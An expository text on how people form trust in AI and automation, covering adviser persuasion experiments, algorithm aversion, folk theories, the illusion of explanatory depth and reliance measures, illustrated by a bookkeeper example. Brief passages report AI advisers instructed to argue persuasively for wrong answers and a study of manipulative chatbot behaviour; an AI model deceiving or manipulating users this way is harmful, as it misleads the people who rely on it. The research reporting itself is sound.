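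In the third experiment, some students received only a one-line hint stating the adviser's answer, to test how much the conversation itself mattered. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Students seem to have learned about the source in much the same way whether or not it argued with them, but the arguments made them far more likely to adopt its answer.

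Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and falls when people learn of errors. In the fourth experiment, 83% of people who disagreed with GPT-5 in their first conversation changed their minds, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a person. After four correct answers, the figure for GPT-5 was 90%, not a significant rise. But most of the first answers GPT-5 argued for were true, and only half of the last ones were. When the researchers compared sets of conversations with similar shares of true answers, persuasion rose from 74% to 90%. A good record probably raises trust somewhat, but trust has little room to rise because it starts high.

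These advisers were far worse than an ordinary assistant, and participants could not tell that they were wrong on purpose. Those in the first experiment who had the always-wrong adviser thought it about equally likely that it was making mistakes and that somebody had instructed it to mislead them. An assistant that is simply mistaken may be easier to catch than one told to persuade. Participants also had no money at stake and talked to the adviser only five times in one session, so people with more to lose might learn more.

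### After a single mistake

The idea that people expect too much of machines at first is older than language models. In 2002, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues published experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs, with help from either a machine or another person. The students said they preferred the machine's help, but they were more likely to disregard the machine than the person. Dzindolet and colleagues explained this by a perfect automation schema, the belief that machines hardly ever fail. An error contradicts this belief, so people notice and remember it, and their trust falls sharply. In experiments they published in 2003, people who saw an aid make mistakes distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had learned why it might err.

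Stephanie Merritt and colleagues developed a questionnaire for this schema in 2015. They expected the schema to consist of high expectations of automation and an all-or-none belief that a machine either works perfectly or is useless, but the two were only weakly related. People with stronger all-or-none beliefs lost more trust after an aid made errors, but people with high expectations did not.

Suppose two users both expect an assistant to be right 90% of the time. The first thinks there is an 80% chance that it is perfect and a 20% chance that it is right only half the time. The second thinks it is equally likely to be right 95% or 85% of the time. After the assistant makes one mistake, the first user knows that it isn't perfect, so she expects it to be right only 50% of the time. The second user's estimate falls only to 87.5%. Both drew the correct conclusion from what they believed, but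 the first user's estimate fell further because her belief was all-or-none.

Tobias Rieger, Eileen Roesler and Dietrich Manzey published contrary evidence in 2022. In three experiments, on loan applications, X-ray images and the control of an industrial plant, participants worked with an AI, a more conventional support system or a human, and some of them saw it fail once. In all three settings, participants trusted the human more than either kind of software. Rieger and colleagues proposed that people have an "imperfect automation schema", meaning they expect from the start that machines will have faults.

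Research on forecasts has produced a similar conflict. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict outcomes such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants could tie their pay either to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had seen the model make errors were less willing to choose it than those who hadn't seen it forecast, even when they had also seen it do better than a person. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues, by contrast, found that participants gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and called this algorithm appreciation.

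### Why the experiments disagree

Differences in what participants had seen explain much of the conflict between Dietvorst's and Logg's findings. Logg's participants usually had no information about how accurate the advice had been, so they could judge the algorithm only by what they expected of algorithms in general. Dietvorst's participants turned against the model after seeing it make errors. People may well think highly of algorithms in the abstract and then lose faith in a particular one.

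The two groups of researchers also gave participants different alternatives to the algorithm. In Logg's main experiments, people received advice either from an algorithm or from other people. Dietvorst's participants often had to choose between the model and their own forecasts, and people tend to overvalue their own judgment. When Logg and colleagues had participants choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened.

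The way people were allowed to respond may also have affected the results. When Logg's participants guessed a person's weight, they moved further toward the algorithm's estimate than toward other people's, which counts as algorithm appreciation. But a participant who moved 45% of the way, which was the average, stayed slightly closer to her own first guess. If she'd had to choose one of the two estimates, she might have chosen her own, and the same opinion of the algorithm would have looked like aversion.

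Rieger and colleagues asked people how much they trusted each helper, which is different from recording whose advice they took. Dzindolet's students, for example, said they preferred the machine but then disregarded it more often. People may also have had different humans in mind. Someone could reasonably trust an experienced colleague more than a program to read an X-ray, but trust the program more than a stranger to guess somebody's weight.

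In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, GPT-5 won people over in 83% of all conversations and human advisers in only 65%. GPT-5 may have persuaded more people simply because it argued better, so the result doesn't settle the matter in favour of appreciation. The human advisers often knew little about the questions and sometimes had to defend an answer they thought was wrong, while GPT-5 wrote messages about four times as long and used mathematics far more often. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 correctly judged it to be an AI. About half of those with a human adviser also thought it was an AI, but this belief made no significant difference to whether people with human advisers changed their minds.

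## The explanations people invent, and the feeling of understanding

Marvin's players could see the size, colour and shape of every object, and they learned at once whether Marvin was right. Most people who use software have neither advantage. They still have to decide what to do next, so they invent an explanation of how the software works and act on it. Researchers call these informal explanations folk theories. For example, if the bookkeeper hasn't noticed the part payments, she may conclude that her assistant gets careless with long lists.

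Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, called a folk theory "folk" because people share it and pick it up from everyday experience or from each other. He called it a "theory" because people apply it to many similar situations, use it to make predictions and let it guide what they do.

### The thermostat as a tap

Kempton chose home thermostats because many people adjust one every day, yet nobody has to study them at school. He interviewed 30 Michigan households about energy in general and 12 people more closely about heating. He found two theories of how a thermostat works. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room temperature and keeps it steady by switching the furnace on and off. In the valve theory, it works like a tap, so a higher setting makes the heat come out faster.

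The feedback theory is close to the truth. These furnaces run at one speed, so a higher setting makes them run longer but not hotter. Suppose a house is at 12 degrees, the furnace warms it by 2 degrees an hour, and the owner wants it at 20. The house will reach 20 in four hours whether she sets the dial to 20 or to 28. If she chooses 28 and forgets about it, the furnace will run for another four hours.

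One man, whom Kempton calls Bill, compared the thermostat to the gas pedal of a car. He thought taps and electric mixers worked the same way, but light switches didn't. When he felt cold, he might turn the heat up high for a while. But because that felt sinful, he sometimes set the temperature he wanted and waited, just as someone with the correct theory would.

Bill also kept his theory despite contrary evidence. He remembered his parents' furnace switching itself on and off at night, and concluded that they had a more sophisticated thermostat. Kempton's questions led him to work out part of the feedback theory, but seven months later he said he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits.

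Kempton roughly estimated that a quarter to a half of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. Of his 12 interviewees, two held the whole theory and at least three held part of it. He also cites a study of 38 houses in Wales, in which 62% of residents said a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned up full. A later British study, *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, also found people with distinct and inaccurate models of their heating.

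Linking a theory to behaviour is harder. Kempton had hourly records of thermostat settings from 26 houses in New Jersey. In one house, somebody changed the setting at least once an hour whenever the family was probably awake, as people would if they were trying to balance a flow of heat by hand. But he had no interviews with these families, and he admits that the people in this house may simply have disagreed about the temperature.

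### Where the wrong theory works

The valve theory often leads people to do sensible things. People who believe it turn up the heat in cold weather. Under the feedback theory this is unnecessary, but in many houses the outlying rooms do get colder. Someone who comes in from the cold will also feel chilly for a while after the air has reached the right temperature, because the walls, the furniture and her clothes are still cold. Setting the thermostat higher for a short time makes her more comfortable.

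The valve theory also correctly predicts that turning the heat down at night saves fuel. One woman told Kempton that her husband disagreed. He understood that the thermostat was a switch, but he reasoned that the furnace would use up all the fuel saved overnight by reheating the house in the morning. He was wrong because a cooler house loses less heat, and over a night and a day the furnace only has to replace the heat the house has lost.

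Kempton may give the valve theory too much credit. Someone who understands the switch can still choose to make the air a few degrees warmer for half an hour. Kempton points out that the husband only needed to add a fact about heat loss to what he already knew, whereas Bill would have had to replace his whole theory. The valve theory also encourages people to fiddle with the dial, which wastes fuel if they forget to turn it back down.

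### Friends who seemed to have stopped posting

People know that they have a thermostat, but they may not know that an algorithm is filtering what they see. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to resemble the American population in age, gender, ethnicity and social class. Facebook used an algorithm to select which of their friends' posts appeared in their feed, but 25 of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that the feed left any out. If they missed a post, they thought they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

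The researchers then showed participants everything their friends had posted, next to the part that Facebook had shown them. Seven of those who hadn't known about the algorithm had assumed that certain friends never posted, and a few thought that friends had left Facebook. One had taken a friend's silence as a sign that they weren't that close. Earlier sections described people who treated software like a person, but these users blamed people they knew for something the software had done.

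The people who knew about the algorithm hadn't learned of it through long use. They had been on Facebook about as long as those who didn't know, and had about as many friends. But they visited Facebook 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the others, and all of them had tried settings that change the feed. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people have to engage actively with such a system to discover how it treats them. Awareness may also lead to engagement, since someone who suspects a filter has a reason to look for its settings.

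Knowing that a filter exists doesn't reveal its rules. Two to six months later, 30 participants answered follow-up questions, and 21 said they had begun trying to influence what Facebook showed them. Some clicked "like" on fewer posts because they expected each click to affect what they would see later. Others clicked it more often to keep certain friends in their feed. They could hardly tell whether any of this worked, because they couldn't see what the feed would have contained otherwise.

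### Drawing a chatbot

A chatbot can involve several companies, and its users have to guess which does what. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 21 Americans invented personal details and had them go through the steps of booking a hotel with two chatbots, then draw where their information went. Google's Gemini, which was still called Bard in most of the interviews, searched Google's own hotel service. ChatGPT used an add-on from the travel company Expedia.

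The drawings of Gemini reflected four theories. Four people thought the chatbot actively handled the booking and exchanged information with Google. Four thought they were dealing with Google through the chatbot, and four thought Gemini and Google were the same thing. The other nine drew their details going straight from the chatbot to the hotel service, without a parent company. When they drew ChatGPT, all 21 left out OpenAI, the company that runs it.

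Participants trusted ChatGPT's arrangement more than Gemini's, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the participants' simpler picture of it. That is plausible, because people won't worry about what a company does with their data if they have left the company out of their drawing. But participants also had opinions about Google, and one refused to give Gemini payment details because of Google's history with privacy. Expedia is also well known in hotel booking, which may have reassured people regardless of what they drew.

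### Private theories about Copilot

In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people from one British university use Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's web browser, which then ran on GPT-4. Participants thought aloud while they looked up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a day out. None had used Copilot before, but all had used other assistants, and nearly all had developed their own way of writing requests.

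Their methods conflicted. Some wrote as much as they could because they believed a detailed request brings a detailed answer. Others kept requests short, or split them into several, because they believed Copilot misses details in long ones. Some wrote as they would to a person because they thought Copilot responded like one. Most had found their method by trial and error, with some help from friends and social media. Nobody mentioned using the companies' instructions.

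Trial and error can easily mislead people when answers vary by chance. Suppose an assistant answers a type of request usefully 60% of the time, however the user words it. Someone who rewords every failed request will find that the new wording works 60% of the time, and may well conclude that she has learned how to ask. The participants believed that wording mattered, and they often blamed themselves when Copilot failed. Many also overlooked chance, thinking that the same question would get the same answer later if Copilot's sources hadn't changed.

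The most common theory was that Copilot searched the web and summarised what it found. This was close to the truth, since Copilot did base its answers on Bing searches. Participants also agreed that it chose the most popular information, but they meant different things by "popular". The word could mean the top search results, the pages with the most clicks, the claim most sources repeated, or the answers earlier users had liked.

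A roughly correct theory of how software works can still lead people to check its answers poorly. Several participants said they would verify important answers with a search engine, although they thought Copilot had got its answers from one. A search would show them if Copilot had misreported a page, but if the page itself was wrong, they might just find the same page again.

Participants also tended to treat a citation as enough reason to trust an answer. One, who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, opened a link that appeared to come from the health service. It led to a course on talking to people in distress, whose name contained the word "thyme". The participant began to doubt the answer, but still thought it was correct because it sounded logical.

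Experts have folk theories too. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that each popular slogan treats a partial truth as the whole story. "Just autocomplete" is partly right, because developers train language models to predict the next word. But someone who relies on the slogan may overlook that a finished product can also search the web or run other programs. A bookkeeper who believes the slogan would expect her assistant to miscount the items in a list, and she would be too pessimistic if it passed the list to an ordinary counting program.

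People also combine theories that don't seem to belong together. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, found that participants explained this behaviour partly by statistics and partly by human-like motives, even when they knew the system was statistical. The explanation they chose affected whether they blamed the chatbot, its designers or themselves.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

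People usually think they can explain more than they can. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their test. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, saying how each step caused the next, and then rated their understanding again.

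People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Their ratings of their own understanding fell after they tried to explain. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) reports that adults recognise this illusion of understanding once they attempt an explanation.

One likely reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker. The person wants to know what to press, and an explanation of radio waves wouldn't help. Chatbots make this confusion easy because anyone who can type can use one.

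Bill, by contrast, called himself ignorant about thermostats but then described a complete theory, with rules and comparisons. Perhaps he felt ignorant because he knew experts had an official explanation that he couldn't remember. So how well people think they understand a device is a poor guide to whether they have a theory about it.

### Judges, recruiters and algorithms

This illusion affects how people compare software with human experts. In three experiments with roughly 400 people each, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (*The Human Black-Box*, 2022) asked participants how well they understood how a decision was made. One experiment involved a judge assessing whether a prisoner would reoffend, another a recruiter assessing video interviews, and the third a radiologist looking for joint disease in scans. Half the participants read that an algorithm did the job instead. Some participants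 rated their understanding straight away, and others first had to explain the process in detail.

| Decision-maker | Rating without explaining first | Rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm in the judge's place | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm in the recruiter's place | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm in the radiologist's place | 3.17 | 2.61 |

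People who had not first tried to explain how the decisions were made rated their understanding of the judge 1.39 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm. Among those who had tried, the gap was only 0.19 points. For the recruiter, the gap after explaining was still 0.80 points. People may really know a little more about how recruiters decide, or one attempt at explaining may not remove the whole illusion. Ratings of algorithms also started lower and had less room to fall, which could account for some of the difference in how far the ratings fell.

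Bonezzi and colleagues explain the illusion by projection: people work out what others think by consulting their own thoughts. (Dreyfuss and Raux use "human projection" more narrowly, for assumptions about which tasks are hard.) Someone who imagines judging a prisoner has a sense of how she would do it and assumes that a judge does much the same. She has less reason to assume this about an algorithm because it is less like her.

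To test this, the researchers told some people that ordinary people find it easy to judge the risk of reoffending, and others that they find it very difficult. The first group felt they understood their own judgment better. They also rated their understanding of a judge higher (4.64 compared with 3.76), but the two groups' ratings of an algorithm hardly differed (3.96 and 3.99). This fits projection, but there may be a simpler explanation. A judge is a person, so a claim about how hard people find the task is also information about judges.

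In another experiment, participants who first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist rated their understanding of the radiologist at 3.25, compared with 4.17 for those who skipped this step. Writing about how they differed from an algorithm did not lower people's ratings of how well they understood it. This again fits projection, but thinking about a radiologist's years of training may also have reminded people how little they knew about the job.

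Bonezzi and colleagues ask whether the law requires too much transparency from algorithms, given that judges and recruiters are opaque too. Their experiments show that people's sense of understanding is a poor basis for treating algorithms and people differently. But the participants didn't have to predict any decisions, which is a different task from explaining them. A lawyer who has appeared before a judge for years may know quite well what he will do without being able to describe how he thinks.

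### When a false theory stops being good enough

Shallow understanding is normal, and people get by with it. Keil argues in *Folkscience* (2003) that people have rough expectations about how things work and rely on others who know more to fill in the rest. He adds in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010) that scientists may not be so different, and that science works anyway. By this standard, it would be unreasonable to expect the bookkeeper to understand language models before using one.

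Whether her theory is good enough depends on how she uses it. She believes the assistant gets careless with long lists, when in fact it miscounts lists that include part payments. If her large clients have long lists and often pay in parts, while her small clients have short lists and pay in full, her theory will predict the errors very well. She will catch most of the mistakes by counting the long lists herself.

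The theory predicted well only because the long lists happened to be the ones with part payments, so she will get into trouble if she uses it to fix the problem. She could cut each list into short pieces and stop checking, but the assistant would still miscount the part payments, now in lists she considers safe. The theory would also fail if she changed nothing and a small client began to pay in parts.

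Bill could keep using his theory because his mistakes did little harm and he could feel whether the house was too hot. The bookkeeper gets no such signal when a count is wrong. Facebook's users didn't get one either, and some misjudged their friends for years.

Relying on people who know more is also harder with a language model. Someone who doubts their theory of how a thermostat works can ask a heating engineer, who knows that it is a switch. The assistant's developers could tell the bookkeeper how they trained it, but they may never have tested it on lists with part payments.

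## How a wrong model becomes misplaced trust

A mistaken belief about software does no harm until somebody acts on it. When the assistant reports 31 overdue invoices, the bookkeeper can enter that figure in the books or count the invoices herself. If a wrong figure costs the same whoever produced it, and counting takes no effort, she should accept the assistant's figure whenever the assistant is more likely than she is to be right about this list. With q for the system's chance of being right on the case at hand and a for the person's own chance, the rule is

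accept if q > a

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) point out in *Who Should I Trust* that a system's chance of being right isn't enough to decide whether to trust it. Even if that chance is low, a person who is even less likely to be right gains nothing by doubting the system.

The bookkeeper doesn't know q, so she has to estimate it, and a wrong mental model gives her a wrong estimate. Suppose she counts 90% of lists correctly, while the assistant gets 95% of plain lists right but only 60% of lists with part payments. She has equal numbers of both.

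| What she believes about the assistant | What she does | Lists counted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| It gets 95% of all lists right | Accepts every count | 77.5% |
| It gets 77.5% of all lists right | Counts every list herself | 90% |
| It gets 95% of plain lists right and 60% of the others | Accepts the plain lists and counts the others | 92.5% |

Someone who has only checked plain lists could easily hold the first belief. The second belief is correct on average, but it leads her to count the plain lists herself, and she makes twice as many mistakes on those as the assistant would. Some wrong beliefs do no harm. For example, if she thought the assistant got 99% of plain lists right, she would still accept those counts, as she should.

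### When mistakes and effort have a price

Counting does take effort, of course. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, add this to the rule. A right decision is worth 1 unit, a wrong one costs β units, and doing the job oneself costs a further λ units. On average, the two choices are worth

accepting: q − (1 − q) × β

doing it oneself: a − (1 − a) × β − λ

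Accepting is at least as good when

q ≥ a − λ / (1 + β)

Suppose the bookkeeper loses half a unit in effort when she counts a list herself. If a mistake loses her 1 unit, she should accept any count with at least a 65% chance of being right (0.9 − 0.5/2). She could do better herself, but not by enough to justify the effort. If a mistake loses her 9 units, the threshold rises to 85%.

This threshold never exceeds 90%, however serious mistakes become, because the bookkeeper makes mistakes too. Vafa and colleagues' threshold reached 99% because it doesn't account for the user's accuracy. Their threshold suits someone who can leave a question unanswered, which a bookkeeper usually can't do.

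Her own mistakes may also do her less harm than the ones she copies. Suppose a client would be three times as angry about an unchecked figure from a chatbot as about an honest slip. Ignoring the effort of counting, she should then accept the chatbot's count only if 3 × (1 − q) is less than 0.1, which means the chance q that it is right must be above about 97%. By that standard, she should count even the plain lists herself. So a person who turns down good advice may still understand the software well.

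Under Bansal and colleagues' rule, a system's accuracy matters only on the cases people accept, so a slightly less accurate system could be more useful. They trained models with this in mind, which usually raised the payoff calculated from the models' stated probabilities but usually lowered the payoff from actual right and wrong decisions.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See (2004) argue in *Trust in Automation* that trust guides how much people rely on automation but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because she has no time to switch it on.

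Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people base trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does and how well it has done it, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. The bookkeeper may trust a count because the last ten were right, because she thinks the assistant goes through a list line by line, or because the company sells it for office work. People also infer one kind of information from another. Ten correct counts may convince her that the assistant goes line by line, so she then expects it to handle part payments, which she has never tested.

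Besides being badly calibrated, her trust can lack resolution, which is how much trust changes when the software's ability changes. If she expects 80% accuracy on plain lists and 75% on lists with part payments, she expects a gap of five percentage points when the real gap is 35. Both estimates are below 90%, so she counts everything herself.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. It is low if a user trusts "the assistant" as a whole instead of trusting it with one kind of list, or if her trust stays the same after an update changes what the assistant can do.

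Lee and See use Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's 1997 distinction between misuse, which is relying on automation inappropriately, and disuse, which is rejecting its capabilities. Their example of misuse is the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers. The bookkeeper misuses the assistant if she accepts every count it gives, and she disuses it when she counts plain lists herself.

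Many researchers classify each decision by how it turned out. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. This is easy to measure, but it can count good decisions as bad ones. If the bookkeeper accepts all the plain lists, as she should, the one in twenty that is wrong will still count as overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also object that this measure treats close calls the same as cases where one choice was clearly better. They prefer to measure how much payoff people lose.

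### Why average trust is a poor measure

Suppose two people each answer ten yes-or-no questions with help from a system that is right about six of them. Both accept seven of its answers. The first accepts all six right answers and one wrong one, so she gets nine questions right. The second accepts three right answers and all four wrong ones, so he gets three right. They relied on the system equally often and might well report the same trust on a questionnaire.

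Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed experiments that tried to measure whether people rely on AI when they should. Only 22 studies from their 729 search results met their criteria. They excluded several for measuring only accuracy, agreement with the AI, or how often people switched to its answer. Agreement is especially hard to interpret when the person would have given the same answer anyway. For this reason, Guo and colleagues define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI.

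Two rates together give a better picture. Agreement is how often people give the system's answer when it is right. Recovery is how often they reject its answer when it is wrong and find the right one. If the system is right with probability p, then

accuracy = p × agreement + (1 − p) × recovery

### Law-school questions with a fallible assistant

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured both rates with 80 science and engineering students. Each student answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and saw ChatGPT-5's answer to each one. The researchers chose difficult questions so that the model was right on six and wrong on four. They paid the students for each correct answer and divided them into four groups of 20, each of which saw different information alongside the model's answer.

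| Shown with the model's answer | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | – |
| The model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 4.00 |
| Explanations by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.80 |
| Explanations by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.45 |

For the last group, the formula gives

0.60 × 0.892 + 0.40 × 0.475 = 0.725

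A student who copied every answer from the model would have scored 60%. Students who saw only its answers scored 48.5%. Compared with copying, they lost 22.5 percentage points by not following the model when it was right and gained 11 by correcting its errors. Students who read its explanations lost only 6.5 points and gained 19, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

Recovery also depends on how good students are at logic, because a student who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one. The study had no group without AI, so the results can't show how the students would have done alone. The paper reports the same test statistic for the differences in recovery as for those in accuracy. One is probably a mistake, so the difference in recovery may be less certain than it looks.

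The trust ratings would have been a poor guide to these results, because they didn't differ significantly between groups even though accuracy ranged from 47% to 72.5%. Students who saw probabilities reported slightly more trust than those who read the expert's explanations, but followed fewer of the model's correct answers.

The second task used visual puzzles, where people choose the missing panel of a grid from eight options. Cohen and colleagues gave ten of these to each of 100 students, and the AI was again right on six. Students working alone got 24.6% right, compared with 53.5% to 60.5% for the four groups with AI help. None of the four did significantly better than the others, and none clearly beat copying every AI answer.

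With the model's explanations, agreement was 84.2% but recovery was only 16.2%. With probabilities, they were 75.8% and 37.5%, though these differences could be due to chance. The puzzle answers came from other systems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a network trained on such puzzles, so the systems, rather than the type of task, may be why explanations seemed to help with verbal problems and not with visual ones.

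Cohen and colleagues also calculated how the students who saw probabilities would have scored under a simple rule. The rule took the AI's answer whenever the AI's two highest probabilities were more than ten percentage points apart, and otherwise kept the student's. The students would have scored 69.5%, nine points more than they did.

People who improve on a weak model's answers can do worse than a strong model, even if their agreement and recovery rates stay the same. If people kept the best LSAT group's agreement rate of 89.2% and recovery rate of 47.5%, they would do better to copy all the model's answers once it was right more than about 81% of the time. With a model that was right 95% of the time, they would score only 87%. Their rates would probably change as the model improved, but they would have to change a lot for people to match it.

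### Do people and AI beat the better of the two?

Experiments often find that people do better with AI than without it, but the AI may do better still on its own. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) therefore compared each combination with the better of the person alone and the AI alone. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

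On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). Combinations also did worse than the better of the two on tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average was positive (g = 0.19), but it was based on only 34 results and wasn't clearly different from zero.

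Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People got 55% of the reviews right on their own and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. They got 81% of the birds right on their own and 90% with help, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

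That may be true, but people who do little better than chance on hotel reviews may also have had little to add to the AI's answers. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) distinguish between combinations that fail because people misjudge when to rely on the AI and those that fail because there was nothing to gain by combining the two. Guo and colleagues found the second problem in another experiment with hotel reviews, where even an ideal decision-maker who saw both answers would have done only slightly better than by always following the AI.

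How much people can add depends on whether they make the same mistakes as the AI. If an AI is right 80% of the time, a person is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, always picking the correct answer when either has it would give 94% accuracy. If the person also gets wrong everything the AI gets wrong, the best possible result is 80%, however well the person judges when to trust the AI. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current models often fail to meet the conditions for a gain from combining their answers with people's on real forecasting questions. Prompts meant to make the models err on different questions from people had limited success.

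Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 results, from 54 experiments, allowed the second comparison, and excluding eight outlying experiments reduces the loss to g = −0.20. Combinations did better where people and AI handled separate parts of a task, but the experiments differed in many other ways, so dividing the work may not be the reason.

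AI agents did nearly all the work for this second analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. In samples of 30 papers, an auditing model from another company matched 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of the decisions about full papers, and it found no errors in the extracted numbers. The researchers' own checks were small, and they warn that different models may make similar errors. Still, the agreement with the 2024 result is reassuring, since the two analyses share hardly any studies.

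### Other reasons for accepting a wrong answer

Suppose the bookkeeper enters the assistant's wrong count for a list with part payments. She may have believed that the assistant rarely miscounts such lists, in which case the mistake came from her model of the machine. She may have known about the problem but been in a hurry and not looked for part payments. Or she may have known that the assistant gets only 60% of these lists right but thought her own counting was even worse, though she counts correctly 90% of the time. Telling her the assistant's error rate would help only in the first case.

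Guo and colleagues make a similar distinction between having wrong beliefs about a system's accuracy and failing to use the available information. They also divide the payoff people lose into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. They reanalyzed an earlier LSAT experiment in which people working with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. They found that people relied on the AI somewhat too much, but this reduced their payoff only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions, so general advice to trust the AI less would have helped little. The reanalysis can't show whether people were unable to tell the questions apart or didn't try.

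An experiment could separate these causes by asking people, before each decision, how likely the system is to be right and how likely they are to be right themselves. If the first estimate is wrong, they have a poor model of the system. If the second is wrong, they misjudge their own accuracy. If both estimates are about right and people still choose the worse option, the cause is more likely to be inattention or some other motive.

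Another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments suggests that poor self-knowledge contributes to misplaced trust. Before seeing the AI's answer to each visual puzzle, 27 students gave their own and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. When the two answers differed, students switched to the AI's 82% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 36% of the time when it was highest. This is sensible if confident students are right more often. But the students got only 37% of the puzzles right alone, while their average confidence was 3.66. They had read that the AI was right about 76% of the time, yet after seeing its answers they still got only 50% right. They knew the AI's overall accuracy, so a lack of that knowledge can't easily explain their low score, though they may have misjudged which puzzles it would get wrong.

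Steyvers and Kumar think something similar may explain algorithm aversion, since people who see a program make mistakes may judge it correctly but overlook that they would have made more themselves. They also describe more encouraging experiments in which people repeatedly decided whether to take an AI's advice. In one, people considered their own confidence, the AI's confidence and the AI's overall accuracy, and came close to the best possible strategy.

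Ma and colleagues tried to make up for people's poor knowledge of their own accuracy. Their participants guessed from personal details whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers worked out the rules each participant seemed to use, then applied them to similar people whose incomes were known to estimate the participant's chance of being right. In an experiment with 293 people, a system that used both this estimate and the AI's own chance of being right led to better decisions about when to trust the AI than one that used only the AI's confidence. The improvement was largest when the AI was wrong. But the method needs similar cases with known answers, and the bookkeeper has these only if somebody has already counted her old lists correctly.

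## Whether explanations and stated confidence help people predict a system

The usual remedy for opaque software is to show people the reasons for its answers or its stated confidence in them. If the bookkeeper asks for an explanation of the 31 overdue invoices, the assistant will write one, and she may feel that she understands the assistant better. Because of the illusion of explanatory depth, that feeling is weak evidence that she does. A better test is whether she can now predict what the assistant will do with the next list.

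A system is simulatable if a person can predict its output for a new input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured how much explanations help people do this. In their forward test, people studied 16 inputs with the right answers and the model's outputs, then predicted the model's outputs for new inputs without looking back. Next they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In their counterfactual test, people saw an input and the model's output and predicted the output for an altered version of that input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

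People could do well in such a test without understanding the model. If a model is right 80% of the time, someone who knows the right answers can predict 80% of its outputs by assuming it is always right. Hase and Bansal prevented this in the forward test by choosing inputs so that the model got half of them wrong.

One study tested how well 32 students could predict the outputs of two models. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other estimated from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The study used five kinds of explanation. LIME, a widely used method, lists the words or details that counted most for or against an output. The others gave a rule, a similar case, a series of small changes that would reverse the output, or a combination of all four.

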